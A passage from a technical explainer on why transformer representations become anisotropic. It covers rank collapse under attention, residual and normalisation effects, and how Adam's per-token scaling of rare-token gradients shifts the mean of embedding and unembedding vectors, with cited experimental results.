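| (0, 5) | (1.8, 2.3) | (−2, 3) | (−0.2, 0.3) |
| (1, 1) | (1.9, 1.9) | (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |

The mean stays the same, and each vector's difference from it shrinks to a tenth of its original size. The average cosine over the three pairs rises from 0.47 to 0.985. A second layer with the same weights would shrink the differences to a hundredth. The value matrix can rotate and stretch the vectors, but it applies the same transformation to every token, so it cannot separate two tokens that have become identical. Researchers call this loss of differences rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

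The cosine rises only because the vectors' mean isn't zero, as with averages from different sequences. The mean of a real sequence is never exactly zero, and once averaging has removed most of the differences between the vectors, even a small mean makes up most of each vector.

### Likeness within and between sequences

A second sequence has the vectors (−5,0), (0,−5) and (−1,−1), which attention pulls toward (−2,−2). The average cosine between tokens in the same sequence is then 0.985, but the cosine between tokens from different sequences is close to −1.

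Random attention pulls the token vectors within each sequence toward a single direction, and unrelated sequences toward unrelated directions. If K long sequences collapse completely onto perpendicular directions, two randomly drawn tokens come from the same sequence about once in K draws, so the overall mean cosine is about 1/K, or 0.06 for 16 sequences. Rank collapse alone therefore doesn't shift the hidden states of a large collection of texts in a common direction. In Li and colleagues' networks, attention amplified such a shift only after feed-forward layers had started one.

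But rank collapse can look like uneven spread. Sixteen fully collapsed sequences contain only 16 different vectors, which span at most 15 dimensions after centring, so the participation ratio is at most 15 even with thousands of tokens. Drawing one token from each of many sequences avoids this problem.

### The rank-collapse theorem

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a bound on how fast the differences disappear. They put the token vectors of a sequence in the rows of a matrix X and subtract the same vector x from every row:

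$$\operatorname{res}(X)=X-\mathbf{1}x^\top$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and x is the vector that minimizes the size of the remainder. The remainder is zero exactly when all tokens have the same vector. Its size $\|\cdot\|_{1,\infty}$ is the geometric mean of its largest column sum and largest row sum of absolute values.

The theorem applies to networks that consist only of self-attention, without residual connections or feed-forward layers. For L layers with H heads each, it states that

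$$\|\operatorname{res}(X_L)\|\le \kappa^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\|\operatorname{res}(X_0)\|^{3^L},\qquad \kappa=\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

where $d_{qk}$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key, and β is an upper limit on the size of the weight matrices. The weights need not be random.

The power of three comes from softmax, which produces the same attention weights when the same number is added to all of a token's scores. Each token's vector can be written as a shared vector plus that token's own difference, of size r. Any part of token i's score for token j that doesn't depend on j then cancels, which leaves two parts. The first depends only on j, so it is the same for every i. The second multiplies the difference of i by the difference of j, so it is of size r². The tokens' attention weights therefore differ by about r². Using these weights to average vectors that differ by about r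 gives outputs that differ by about r³.

This argument doesn't require flat attention. If every token puts 90% of its weight on the same word, the outputs are still nearly identical.

For a single layer the bound is $r' \le \kappa r^3$, or equivalently $\sqrt\kappa\,r' \le (\sqrt\kappa\,r)^3$. If $\sqrt\kappa\,r$ starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Dong and colleagues call this rate doubly exponential, because the exponent $3^L$ itself grows exponentially with the depth $L$. But if $\sqrt\kappa\,r$ starts above 1, the bound grows with depth and is uninformative. By a rough calculation, the starting value is about 3,000 for BERT's initial weights and 512 normalised tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee collapse in such a network, although Dong and colleagues observed collapse in a far wider range of cases than the theorem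 covers.

A direct calculation for random weights explains why. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores between perpendicular tokens, and let T be the number of tokens. If the tokens start out perpendicular, the dot product of two attention outputs is about $1/T$ and their squared length is about $e^{s^2}/T$. One layer therefore raises the cosine from 0 to about $e^{-s^2}$, which is 0.91 at BERT's initial scale. If we rescale the vectors to their original length before the next layer, small scores change a cosine c between all pairs to c′, where

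$$1-c'\approx\frac{s^2(1-c)^3}{c\,T}$$

The gap 1 − c is proportional to the squared difference between two tokens, so this is the same cubic rate as in the theorem. With 512 tokens, the cosine is within 2 × 10⁻⁷ of 1 after two layers.

Longer sequences collapse faster because T is in the denominator. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this rank collapse in width, where width is the context length. A gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix causes the collapse. In the three-token example, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first leaves the part that all tokens share unchanged, and the other two shrink the differences between tokens. The paper proposes removing the dominant direction from the attention matrices.

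Dong and colleagues also tested BERT, Albert and XLNet on 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. All three collapsed rapidly without residual connections, both before and after training, but not with them.

Their case for feed-forward layers is weaker. In the theorem, such a layer multiplies κ by the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two vectors. This loosens the upper bound but doesn't show that the layer restores lost differences. Random ReLU layers raise the cosine between any two vectors, which makes their directions more alike. In the experiments, feed-forward layers didn't noticeably slow the collapse, although Dong and colleagues caution that removing the residual connections had given these layers unfamiliar inputs.

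### How strong the residual connections must be

Residual connections counteract the collapse by adding each token's original vector to the attention output. Dong and colleagues prove that, with these connections, infinitely many choices of weights preserve the differences between token vectors at any depth. Their simplest example sets all value weights to zero, which switches attention off. The proof doesn't establish what happens with ordinary random weights.

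Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) analyze that case in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*. They assume perfectly uniform attention and multiply each attention output by a factor α before adding it to the input. They also replace the feed-forward activation function with a linear one, so feed-forward layers cannot create a shift in their model.

The random value matrix turns the average in a new direction, so on average the attention output is perpendicular to the input and their squared lengths add up. For n perpendicular tokens of equal length, their formulas give an average cosine after L layers of

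$$c_L=\frac{G-1}{G-1+n},\qquad G=(1+\alpha^2)^L$$

The table shows the result for 512 tokens.

| Layers | Cosine with α = 1 | Cosine with α = 1/√L |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.003 |
| 24 | 0.99997 | 0.003 |

For any fixed nonzero α, the cosine approaches 1 as layers are added, so residual connections only delay the collapse. If α shrinks as $1/\sqrt L$, G stays below e and the differences between token vectors persist at any depth.

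Small initial weights have the same effect as a small α. BERT's initial value and output matrices together multiply the variance of the average by 0.094, which corresponds to an α of 0.31. With this α, the formula gives a cosine of 0.004 after 12 layers and 0.13 after 48.

The position of layer normalisation also affects how fast the cosine rises. The original transformer and BERT use post-norm, which normalises the sum of each sublayer's input and output. Most later language models use pre-norm, which normalises only the copy of the running sum that enters each sublayer. The sum itself keeps growing, so each new attention output changes it less. Noci and colleagues found that the cosine rose more slowly with pre-norm when they left α at 1. With the $1/\sqrt L$ factor, normalisation made little difference.

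Dropout, a training technique that sets a random fraction p of coordinates to zero, also prevents complete collapse. Two identical token vectors lose different coordinates, which lowers their cosine similarity to about 1 − p. In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) found that with p = 0.1 the correlation between tokens settled at a value below 1. Dropout is normally turned off after training, which removes this protection.

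Collapse makes it hard for a network to learn where to attend, because averaging identical vectors gives the same result whatever the attention weights are. Noci and colleagues show that the squared gradient for queries and keys is proportional to (1 − c)², where c is the cosine between tokens, so at a cosine of 0.89 it is about 1% of its value for perpendicular tokens. The value weights still receive a gradient. In a German–English translation test with plain gradient descent, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 31.4 to 32.8 when they applied the $1/\sqrt L$ factor and removed layer normalisation, so the factor may not account for the whole gain.

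### Flat attention and saturated attention

Uniform attention is one end of a range. Giorlandino and Goldt (2026), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, developed a theory of the whole range for an untrained transformer with layer normalisation, residual connections and feed-forward layers. They treat the attention scores as correlated Gaussian random numbers. This lets them use the random energy model, a statistical physics model of a system that spreads over many states with random energies. In attention, the states are the tokens a query can attend to.

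Whether attention is flat or concentrated depends on s and on the sequence length T. Write the scores as $s\,g_j$, where the $g_j$ are standard normal. Softmax divides by the sum of the terms $e^{s g_j}$, and in a very large sample the tokens with $g_j$ near s contribute most to that sum. Among T tokens, the largest $g_j$ is about $\sqrt{2\ln T}$. If s is smaller than this, many tokens have $g_j$ near s and share the weight. If s is larger, no $g_j$ reaches s, and the tokens with the few highest scores get nearly all the weight.

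With s written as $\beta\sqrt{\ln T}$, the critical value for perpendicular tokens is $\beta_c=\sqrt2$. It is higher for tokens that are already alike, because the part that all keys share adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the softmax. For tokens with cosine c, the same calculation gives

$$\beta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-c}}$$

A sequence that has partly collapsed therefore needs larger query and key weights to leave the flat regime.

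Attention leads to rank collapse below the critical value and to entropy collapse above it. In entropy collapse, each token attends to very few others, so its attention weights have low entropy. This preserves differences between tokens. If each token copied one randomly chosen token, two outputs would on average be as different as two inputs. But entropy collapse also makes training unstable, because small changes in the scores can change which token gets copied.

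BERT's initial weights are far inside the flat regime. For 512 perpendicular tokens the critical standard deviation is about 3.5, more than ten times BERT's 0.31. Whether the tokens actually collapse then depends on the second parameter, the strength of the residual connection. Giorlandino and Goldt apply α to the path that skips the sublayer, so a large α protects the differences, whereas in Noci and colleagues' notation a small one does. With flat attention, long sequences and a value matrix that preserves length, one attention sublayer changes the cosine to

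$$1-c'=\frac{\alpha^2(1-c)}{\alpha^2+c}$$

When c is close to 1, a sublayer halves the remaining gap if α = 1 and keeps 91% of it if α² = 10.

Giorlandino and Goldt used the theory to draw trainability diagrams, which show whether a network can learn at a given weight scale and residual connection strength. They tested the predictions by training 60-layer BERT-style models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and the results matched. This supports the theory more strongly than comparing cosines at initialisation would, because it connects the starting state to success in training.

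The threshold is exact only for extremely long sequences. For 512 tokens, ln T is 6.2, so attention changes gradually from flat to saturated. The theory also fits BERT better than it fits text generators, which use causal attention. Each token in a text generator can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the effective T is 1 for the first token and grows with position.

### One untrained BERT block with shifted inputs

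Godey and colleagues tested how a single untrained transformer block changes input vectors that share a shift. They initialised the block and a table of token embeddings as in BERT, and drew 16 sequences of 512 tokens. They added the same random vector b to every token embedding, and repeated the measurement with increasing norms of b.

At every length of b, the output vectors had a slightly higher mean cosine than the inputs. A calculation from BERT's initial weights gives a similar increase. If the inputs have a mean cosine of 0.5, attention adds an average with 0.094 times the variance, which raises the cosine to about 0.52. If the inputs are perpendicular, attention adds almost nothing to the cosine, and the GELU in the feed-forward sublayer raises it to about 0.01. By the same calculation, 12 such blocks would raise the mean cosine of perpendicular inputs to about 0.2. The tendency is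 therefore mild at this weight scale, and attention isn't its only source.

Godey and colleagues also found a fixed point, a length of b at which inputs and outputs are equally long on average. It is of the same order as the length of the hidden states in a trained BERT, and they suggest that hidden states stabilise near it. Layer normalisation is a simpler explanation. It is the last step of a BERT block, and before training it gives every output vector of 768 coordinates a length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. The token embeddings start at a length of about 0.55, and adding a longer b lengthens them, so at some point their length must equal that of the outputs. Trained BERT blocks also end with layer normalisation, which would explain why their hidden states have a similar length.

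Their third result is that attention became sharper as b grew, with higher maximum weights and lower minimum weights, although the effect was small for short b. Expanding the score shows where this comes from. Let M be the product of the query and key matrices, including the usual scaling. Leaving out the query and key biases, which BERT initialises at zero, the score of token i for token j is

$$(x_i+b)^\top M (x_j+b)=x_i^\top M x_j+b^\top M x_j+x_i^\top M b+b^\top M b$$

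The last two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. One of them, $b^\top M b$, can shift all the scores up or down together, depending on the random draw. Godey and colleagues saw shifts in both directions, but these don't affect the attention weights. The sharpening comes from $b^\top M x_j$, which grows with b and doesn't depend on i.

A shift in the inputs therefore makes all tokens attend to the same few keys. This differs from the saturated attention in Giorlandino and Goldt's theory, where tokens have different attention patterns and stay distinct. When tokens share a pattern, their attention outputs become alike however sharp the pattern is, as in Dong and colleagues' proof.

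The experiment also doesn't show whether a shift helps attention become sharp, or whether training favours sharp attention and creates a shift as a result. In an earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot acknowledge that the block experiment shows only properties at initialisation. The later version adds an analysis of how queries and keys shift during training.

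### The same starting point, different outcomes

The clearest evidence that the starting state doesn't decide the final one comes from causal models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-style networks with 48 layers and about 180 million parameters in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*. They tracked token similarity, the share of the token vectors' total squared length in a sequence that comes from their mean vector.

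At initialisation, each attention sublayer raised the similarity between token vectors. Subtracting the uniform average over earlier tokens from the attention matrix, to test whether averaging was the cause, removed most of the increase. The SwiGLU feed-forward layers slightly lowered the similarity, which fits the earlier calculation that random SwiGLU layers create almost no common shift. Similarity grew faster with post-norm than with pre-norm.

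The outcome then depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The post-norm model trained stably for all 40,000 steps with a maximum rate of 0.0006, but collapsed after about 2,600 steps with a maximum rate of 0.0008. The last layer's token vectors became nearly identical, and the loss jumped to about the level of a model that ignores context and predicts each token by its overall frequency.

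Wang and colleagues also explain why a collapsed model has trouble recovering. The sums before each normalisation grow. In a post-norm network, dividing by their size shrinks the whole gradient as it passes back to earlier layers, and over many layers it almost vanishes. With pre-norm, the residual path carries part of the gradient back unchanged. What triggers the sudden collapse at a particular step remains unexplained.

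How strongly a transformer tends towards rank collapse at initialisation therefore depends on the residual connections, the position of normalisation and the scale of the weights. Training can overcome this tendency or make it worse. Collapse can also be partial in working transformers. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium and in vision transformers, large groups of tokens have a cosine similarity of about 1 with one another while other tokens remain distinct.

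## How the training loss and the optimiser shift the token embeddings

Although random layers can make hidden states similar before training, token embeddings and unembedding vectors normally start as independent random draws centred on zero, so they are almost isotropic at first. If these vectors have a common shift after training, training must have caused it. The cause could be the loss, which determines the gradients, the optimiser, which uses the gradients to update the weights, or both.

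### The gradient for each unembedding vector

Let h be the last hidden state at one position in a text, and let $w_i$ be the unembedding vector of vocabulary item i. The model's score for that item, its logit, is $z_i = w_i\cdot h$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$. If token t comes next, the loss is

$$L=-\ln p_t=-z_t+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A small increase in $z_i$ changes the second term at the rate $p_i$. It changes the first term at the rate −1 if i is the correct token, and not at all otherwise. The logit $z_i$ in turn changes with $w_i$ at the rate h, which gives

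$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=(p_i-y_i)\,h$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each vector against its gradient. The correct token's vector therefore moves toward h in proportion to $1-p_t$, and every other vector moves away from h in proportion to its predicted probability. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.7 and two other tokens 0.2 and 0.1, the three vectors would move by 0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, times the learning rate.

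### The explanation from rare tokens

At each training step, the correct token's embedding moves toward the hidden state and every other token's embedding moves away from it. A token that makes up one millionth of the training text therefore moves away from a hidden state 999,999 times for each time it moves toward one. In 2019, Gao and colleagues proposed an explanation of anisotropy based on rare tokens. As Godey and colleagues summarise it, rare and unused tokens tend to push all representations away from the origin in one direction. Biś and colleagues called the mechanism the common enemy effect, because all the incorrect tokens move away from the same hidden state. They also found that token embeddings are nearly isotropic after centring.

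These pushes on a rare token add up only if the hidden states have a common shift. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the pushes would largely cancel. Random GELU layers produce a common shift before training. A shift is also useful during training in the many models without output biases (constants added to the logits), because a component shared by all hidden states is the simplest way for these models to favour frequent tokens in every context.

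In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of rare tokens by training a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They classed 30% of the vocabulary as frequent, 50% as medium and 20% as rare. Early in training, the rare tokens drifted away from the rest, and the other groups followed.

They then repeated the training with the rare tokens' vectors frozen at their initial values. The partition-function score, which is 1 when the softmax sum is equal in all tested directions, rose from 0.29 to 0.74 for the whole matrix. For the frequent tokens alone it rose from 0.43 to 0.84, although nothing had constrained those vectors. Perplexity barely changed on frequent tokens but rose from 814 to 3,018 on rare tokens, as expected when their vectors are never updated.

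Yu and colleagues split the gradient for rare tokens into three parts: the pull toward hidden states where the rare token is correct, the push away from those where a more frequent token is correct, and the push away from those where another rare token is correct. Switching off only the last part left the score at 0.32, close to the original, and they concluded that the push from more frequent targets is the main cause. Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens that push for tokens that rarely appeared in recent batches. In a longer comparison, it raised the score from 0.38 to 0.81 and cut perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

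### Why plain gradient descent leaves the mean in place

Counting pushes and pulls ignores their size. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that the gradients cancel exactly when summed over the vocabulary:

$$\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\Big(\sum_i p_i-\sum_i y_i\Big)h=(1-1)\,h=0$$

The many small pushes are together as large as the one pull, so the gradients cancel when summed over all tokens. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times a learning rate that is the same for all weights, so each step leaves the mean unembedding vector unchanged. SGD with momentum also leaves it unchanged, because it uses a running sum of past gradients, and these cancel too. Under SGD, the common enemy effect can therefore move individual tokens a long way without moving their mean.

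Language models are rarely trained with SGD. The usual choice is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Leaving out small corrections, it changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}$$

where η is the learning rate. Rare tokens mostly have tiny gradients, so their v is small and Adam enlarges their updates. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v during training and found it roughly proportional to token frequency, with linear fits explaining 85% of the variance on average. At that rate, Adam multiplies the gradient of a token 10,000 times rarer than another by a factor 100 times larger.

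The effect appears even with a vocabulary of three tokens. Suppose that A makes up 70% of the text, B 20% and C 10%, that every hidden state is the single number 1, and that the untrained model gives each token a probability of 1/3. The gradient for A is −2/3 when A comes next and 1/3 otherwise, which averages −0.367. The table shows the changes as multiples of the learning rate, calculated with m and v at their long-run averages for these predictions.

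| Token | Average gradient, m | Root mean square, √v | Change under SGD | Change under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (70%) | −0.367 | 0.587 | +0.367 | +0.625 |
| B (20%) | +0.133 | 0.422 | −0.133 | −0.316 |
| C (10%) | +0.233 | 0.380 | −0.233 | −0.614 |
| Sum | 0 | | 0 | −0.305 |

Adam multiplies the change for A by 1.7 and the change for C by 2.6, so the pushes now outweigh the pull. The mean moves away from the hidden states, by −0.102 times the learning rate at every step.

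This also gives a better interpretation of the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Under SGD, removing the pushes on rare tokens would upset the balance and create a small shift toward the hidden states. In the experiments, removing them instead made the vectors more isotropic, which suggests that the optimiser had been inflating those pushes. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk interpret the result the same way.

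In the three-token example the drift stops once the model predicts 70%, 20% and 10%, because every average gradient is then zero. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, describes a mechanism that can keep it going. Adam's v is not constant in time. It jumps when a rare token appears, so Adam shrinks the one large pull, and then decays until the next appearance, so Adam enlarges the small pushes in between. Kar proves that, in each coordinate, the mean vector changes at every step by

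$$-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_i(s_i,\,m_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the factor by which the optimiser scales token i's update, and the covariance runs over the vocabulary. In the three-token example, $s_i$ is $1/\sqrt{v_i}$ and the covariance is 0.102. An optimiser that scales all tokens alike has a covariance of zero.

The mean also stays fixed under some optimisers that rescale whole matrices instead of single weights, such as Shampoo and Muon. Kar tested this on a one-layer classifier with 512 classes, a quarter of which never occurred. SGD, Shampoo, Muon and three related methods kept the mean vector fixed to within rounding error, while Adam and five other methods moved it by between 0.36 and 1.4. The result has limited bearing on current practice, since *Ember* (2026) reports that developers still train vocabulary matrices with Adam. DeepSeek V4, for example, uses Muon only for its linear layers.

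Kar also derives that the predicted probability of a rare token settles below its true frequency, assuming the token appears at regular intervals and Adam runs without momentum. It settles at 77% of the true frequency if the gap between appearances equals the time over which v fades, and at 3% if the gap is ten times as long. With a common setting of Adam and batches of 4,096 tokens, the 77% figure applies to tokens with a frequency of about 1 in 80,000. With batches of 500,000 tokens, it applies only to tokens as rare as 1 in 10 million, so the bias should affect large-scale training much less. Subtracting the mean vector cannot correct this bias, because the bias differs from token to token.

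### Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose a remedy, Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's v with the average of v over the vocabulary. All tokens then share one effective learning rate, as under SGD, but the optimiser still adapts it during training. In the three-token example, the shared divisor is 0.471, and the changes become +0.778, −0.283 and −0.495, which sum to zero. They apply Coupled Adam only to the vocabulary matrix.

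All the models use weight tying, so each vector is both a token embedding and an unembedding vector. The relative mean length in the table is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Each cell gives the value for standard Adam first and Coupled Adam second.

| Parameters, training tokens | Test loss | Partition-function score | Relative mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
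| 125M, 20B | 3.03, 2.97 | 0.10, 0.83 | 0.82, 0.03 |
| 1.3B, 26B | 2.433, 2.448 | 0.50, 0.96 | 0.45, 0.03 |
| 1.3B, 105B | 2.278, 2.277 | 0.40, 0.82 | 0.43, 0.09 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 2.257, 2.273 | 0.51, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.06 |
| 2.6B, 210B | 2.131, 2.129 | 0.34, 0.65 | 0.41, 0.14 |

The first row averages three runs. If all the vectors had the same length, the relative mean lengths in that row would correspond to a mean cosine of about 0.67 under standard Adam and 0.001 under Coupled Adam. Coupled Adam also raised the correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.05 to 0.57. This single change to the optimiser removes nearly all of the common shift, which is strong evidence that Adam's scaling causes it.

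Coupled Adam's benefit to the model itself is less clear. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the two larger models had a higher loss under Coupled Adam and scored slightly lower on reasoning and comprehension tasks. With four times as much text, Coupled Adam was ahead by 0.001 and 0.002. Each of these figures comes from one run, so gains that small could be chance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the weaker results come from the larger batches in these experiments, which meant fewer training steps for the same amount of text.

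Some shift remains, and it grows with model size and training length, reaching 0.14 in the last row. Weight tying is the most likely reason. A tied vector also receives a gradient from its use at the input, and these input gradients don't have to sum to zero across the vocabulary. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk proposed this explanation but did not train an untied model to test it.

Their additional runs with the 125M model show that the partition-function score depends strongly on vector length. Dividing the shared v by 32, making the updates 5.7 times larger, lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.01, almost the worst possible value. The relative mean length rose only from 0.03 to 0.06, and the loss rose from 2.97 to 2.98. The mean vector in that run was 1.32 units long, so a typical vector must have been about 22 units long.

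Coupled Adam leaves the embeddings unevenly spread across directions as well. In the 125M model, the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix was 1.7% of the largest, so the squared length along the widest direction was more than 3,000 times that along the narrowest. The mean vector can't explain this gap, because it accounts for less than 0.1% of the total squared length, which is less than an equal share for one of 768 directions. The paper reports no measure of the whole spectrum, so how the directions in between compare is unknown.

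SGD with momentum on the vocabulary matrix kept the vectors about as well centred, with a score of 0.98 and a relative mean length of 0.02. With the best learning rate found, its loss with 20 billion tokens was 3.00, between those of Coupled Adam and standard Adam.

### Centring the output vectors

Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes all logits equally, and softmax cancels the change, so the model's predictions stay the same. For example, subtracting the mean unembedding vector μ from each one subtracts the mean logit, μ·h, from every logit, where h is the final hidden state. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, nevertheless found that removing the mean during training makes it more stable.

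μ-centering subtracts the mean token embedding, μ, from every token embedding after each training step, while μ-loss adds a small multiple of $\|\mu\|^2$ to the loss. Both were tested on models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At the best learning rate, neither method changed the loss by more than 0.01. At high learning rates, the logits of ordinary models grew very large and training diverged, but the centred models kept learning.

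They average how far the loss exceeds the best loss across the seven learning rates. For the largest model without weight tying, this average was 0.41 with ordinary training, 0.06 with either form of centring, and 0.11 with z-loss, an established method that penalises large softmax sums. Results with weight tying were similar. They conclude that anisotropic embeddings cause the logits to diverge.

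The mean vector adds the same constant to every logit, and softmax cancels it. Kar and Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, both show that in exact arithmetic, with untied matrices and no weight decay, the mean vector affects neither the predictions nor any gradient that the rest of the model receives. The constant can still cause trouble because computers round. BF16, a number format common in training, keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4, so logits of 1,000 and 1,001 become the same number, and the model loses a difference that would have made one token 2.7 times as likely as the other.

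Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the precision of the output layer in models with 28 million parameters. Training diverged earliest when the whole calculation used BF16, later when only part of it did, and not at all in FP32, which has 24 significant bits. The logits also grew in FP32 but did no harm. Training the unembedding matrix with SGD and momentum kept the logits almost constant and prevented divergence even in mixed precision.

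The mean shift may not be the only cause of divergence. In a sweep over learning rates with larger models, Chen and colleagues combined μ-centering with an Adam setting that averages gradients over a longer period. At the highest learning rate, training with Adam still diverged, while training with SGD and momentum remained stable. Since centring keeps the mean logit at zero, something else must have destabilised the Adam runs.

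### Batch size, weight decay and effective rank

Kulkarni and colleagues varied several optimiser settings other than the update rule in their 108 small language models. The models follow the design of OLMo, an openly documented family, and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens with Adam and weight decay. The main measure was the uncentred effective rank of the unembedding matrix, as a share of its maximum.

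Larger batches consistently gave a higher effective rank, and the effect was strongest in the smallest models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients of small batches and pull the vectors into similar directions. A simpler explanation is that training with small batches takes more steps, so the vectors drift steadily further from their nearly isotropic starting point. Every model in this comparison trained on 8 billion tokens, so a batch of 32 sequences meant 16 times as many steps as a batch of 512.

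Stronger weight decay also raised the effective rank and lowered the mean cosine. At least the drop in mean cosine is probably because decay shrinks the contribution of old updates, so a drift in a constant direction has less time to build up relative to updates that vary in direction. Decay doesn't change angles directly, because it shrinks the mean and the differences between vectors by the same factor.

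The learning rate had little consistent effect. Effective rank was higher with more training text, but the batch size also increased with the amount of text, from 32 to 512 sequences, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Several changes to the architecture had almost no effect on the mean cosine of the unembedding vectors. In the models with 28 million parameters, it was 0.76 with ReLU, 0.80 with GELU and 0.79 with SwiGLU. Random ReLU layers shift the hidden states far more than random SwiGLU layers should, but this initial difference barely affects the trained unembedding matrix. The position of layer normalisation and the choice of training text had similarly small effects.

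High effective rank often went with low loss, but the link was weak after controlling for the training settings. The rank correlation was −0.70 across all models, and fell to −0.13 in one analysis and −0.26 in another with those controls. Adding effective rank did not improve a prediction based on model size, compute and training text. The smallest models had both their lowest loss and their lowest effective rank with weak weight decay. Effective rank also did not predict how well models learned from further training on code, or how much they forgot. It did matter for compression, where some of the smallest models with very low effective rank performed well until Kulkarni and colleagues rounded their weights to fewer bits, and then deteriorated badly.

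Small Pythia models get worse near the end of training, and earlier work attributed this to the low rank of their unembedding matrices. In Pythia-14M, the loss rises just as the effective rank drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model of the same size and configuration, except that its attention and feed-forward sublayers run one after the other instead of in parallel. Its loss did not rise, and its effective rank did not drop sharply. A second version, trained on less text with smaller batches, ended with a much lower effective rank and still did not get worse. Low rank alone is therefore not enough to cause the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues conjecture that the parallel design may contribute.

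Their appendix also reports an "IsoScore", calculated as the entropy of the eigenvalue shares divided by the maximum possible entropy. The original IsoScore depends on the participation ratio, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

### Character and byte models

If rare vocabulary items cause anisotropy, models without a large vocabulary should have less of it. Godey and colleagues tested this with models that read text as characters or bytes. CharacterBERT builds its word vectors from characters but still predicts whole words. CANINE reads characters and comes in two versions, one trained to predict word fragments and the other to predict characters. MANTa-LM and ByT5 read and produce bytes.

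Godey and colleagues computed hidden states for the WikiText-103 validation texts and measured their mean cosine similarity in every layer. All the models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Models with only characters or bytes as input and output tended to be more anisotropic than the others, and ByT5's decoder had extremely high mean cosine similarity.

This is good evidence that rare words are not the only source of anisotropy in hidden states. It is much weaker evidence about vocabulary vectors, which Godey and colleagues did not measure here. Small vocabularies also have rare items. Of the 256 possible byte values, 13 never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, and others are very uncommon. A byte model trained with Adam could therefore develop the same shift in its unembedding matrix.

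There is a more basic reason not to expect the rare-token account to explain hidden states. The gradient that the loss sends back to the last hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,w_i$$

Adding the same vector to every $w_i$ leaves the sum $\sum_i (p_i-y_i)w_i$ unchanged, because the factors $p_i-y_i$ sum to zero. So in an untied model, apart from rounding and weight decay, a common shift of the unembedding vectors does not affect how the hidden states develop. Godey and colleagues also noted that it was unclear why pushing rare items away should cause a drift in deeper layers. Weight tying is one way this could happen, because shifting the unembedding matrix then also shifts the input to the first layer.

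To test whether the anisotropy was a common shift, they checked, for each model, whether layers with a longer mean hidden state also had a higher mean cosine. They found a significant correlation for all the character-based models except the character-predicting CANINE and MANTa-LM. These exceptions are not evidence against a common shift, because the absolute length of the mean can vary independently of the mean cosine if the hidden states grow or shrink from layer to layer.

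### Token embeddings that stay nearly orthogonal

Many current models have token embeddings with hardly any common shift. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) calculated the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in 45 open models and took the mean plus two standard deviations as a threshold for each model. For isotropic vectors with 4,096 coordinates, this threshold would be 0.03. The measured threshold was below 0.1 in 31 of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B at 0.055, and above 0.2 in the other 14, with the highest value, 0.999, in Gemma 7B.

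The rare-token account predicts these results for models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The push away from the hidden state acts on the unembedding vectors. An untied token embedding receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the input, so a rare token's embedding stays close to its random initial value. Guha found that nearly all the models above 0.2 use weight tying. In untied models, the embedding and the unembedding vector of the same token were largely perpendicular, and the cosines among unembedding vectors were distributed noticeably differently from those among embeddings.

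Llama-3.2-1B and TinyLlama both have 2,048 dimensions, but the threshold is 0.28 for Llama, which ties its matrices, and 0.06 for TinyLlama, which doesn't. Model width therefore doesn't explain the difference. The two models also differ in vocabulary and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tying.

Kulkarni and colleagues did make a controlled comparison, for the unembedding matrix, and there weight tying reduced anisotropy:

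| Parameters | Mean cosine, untied | Mean cosine, tied | Effective rank, untied | Effective rank, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 0.91 | 0.87 | 49% | 56% |
| 28M | 0.79 | 0.69 | 74% | 81% |
| 75M | 0.66 | 0.56 | 85% | 88% |

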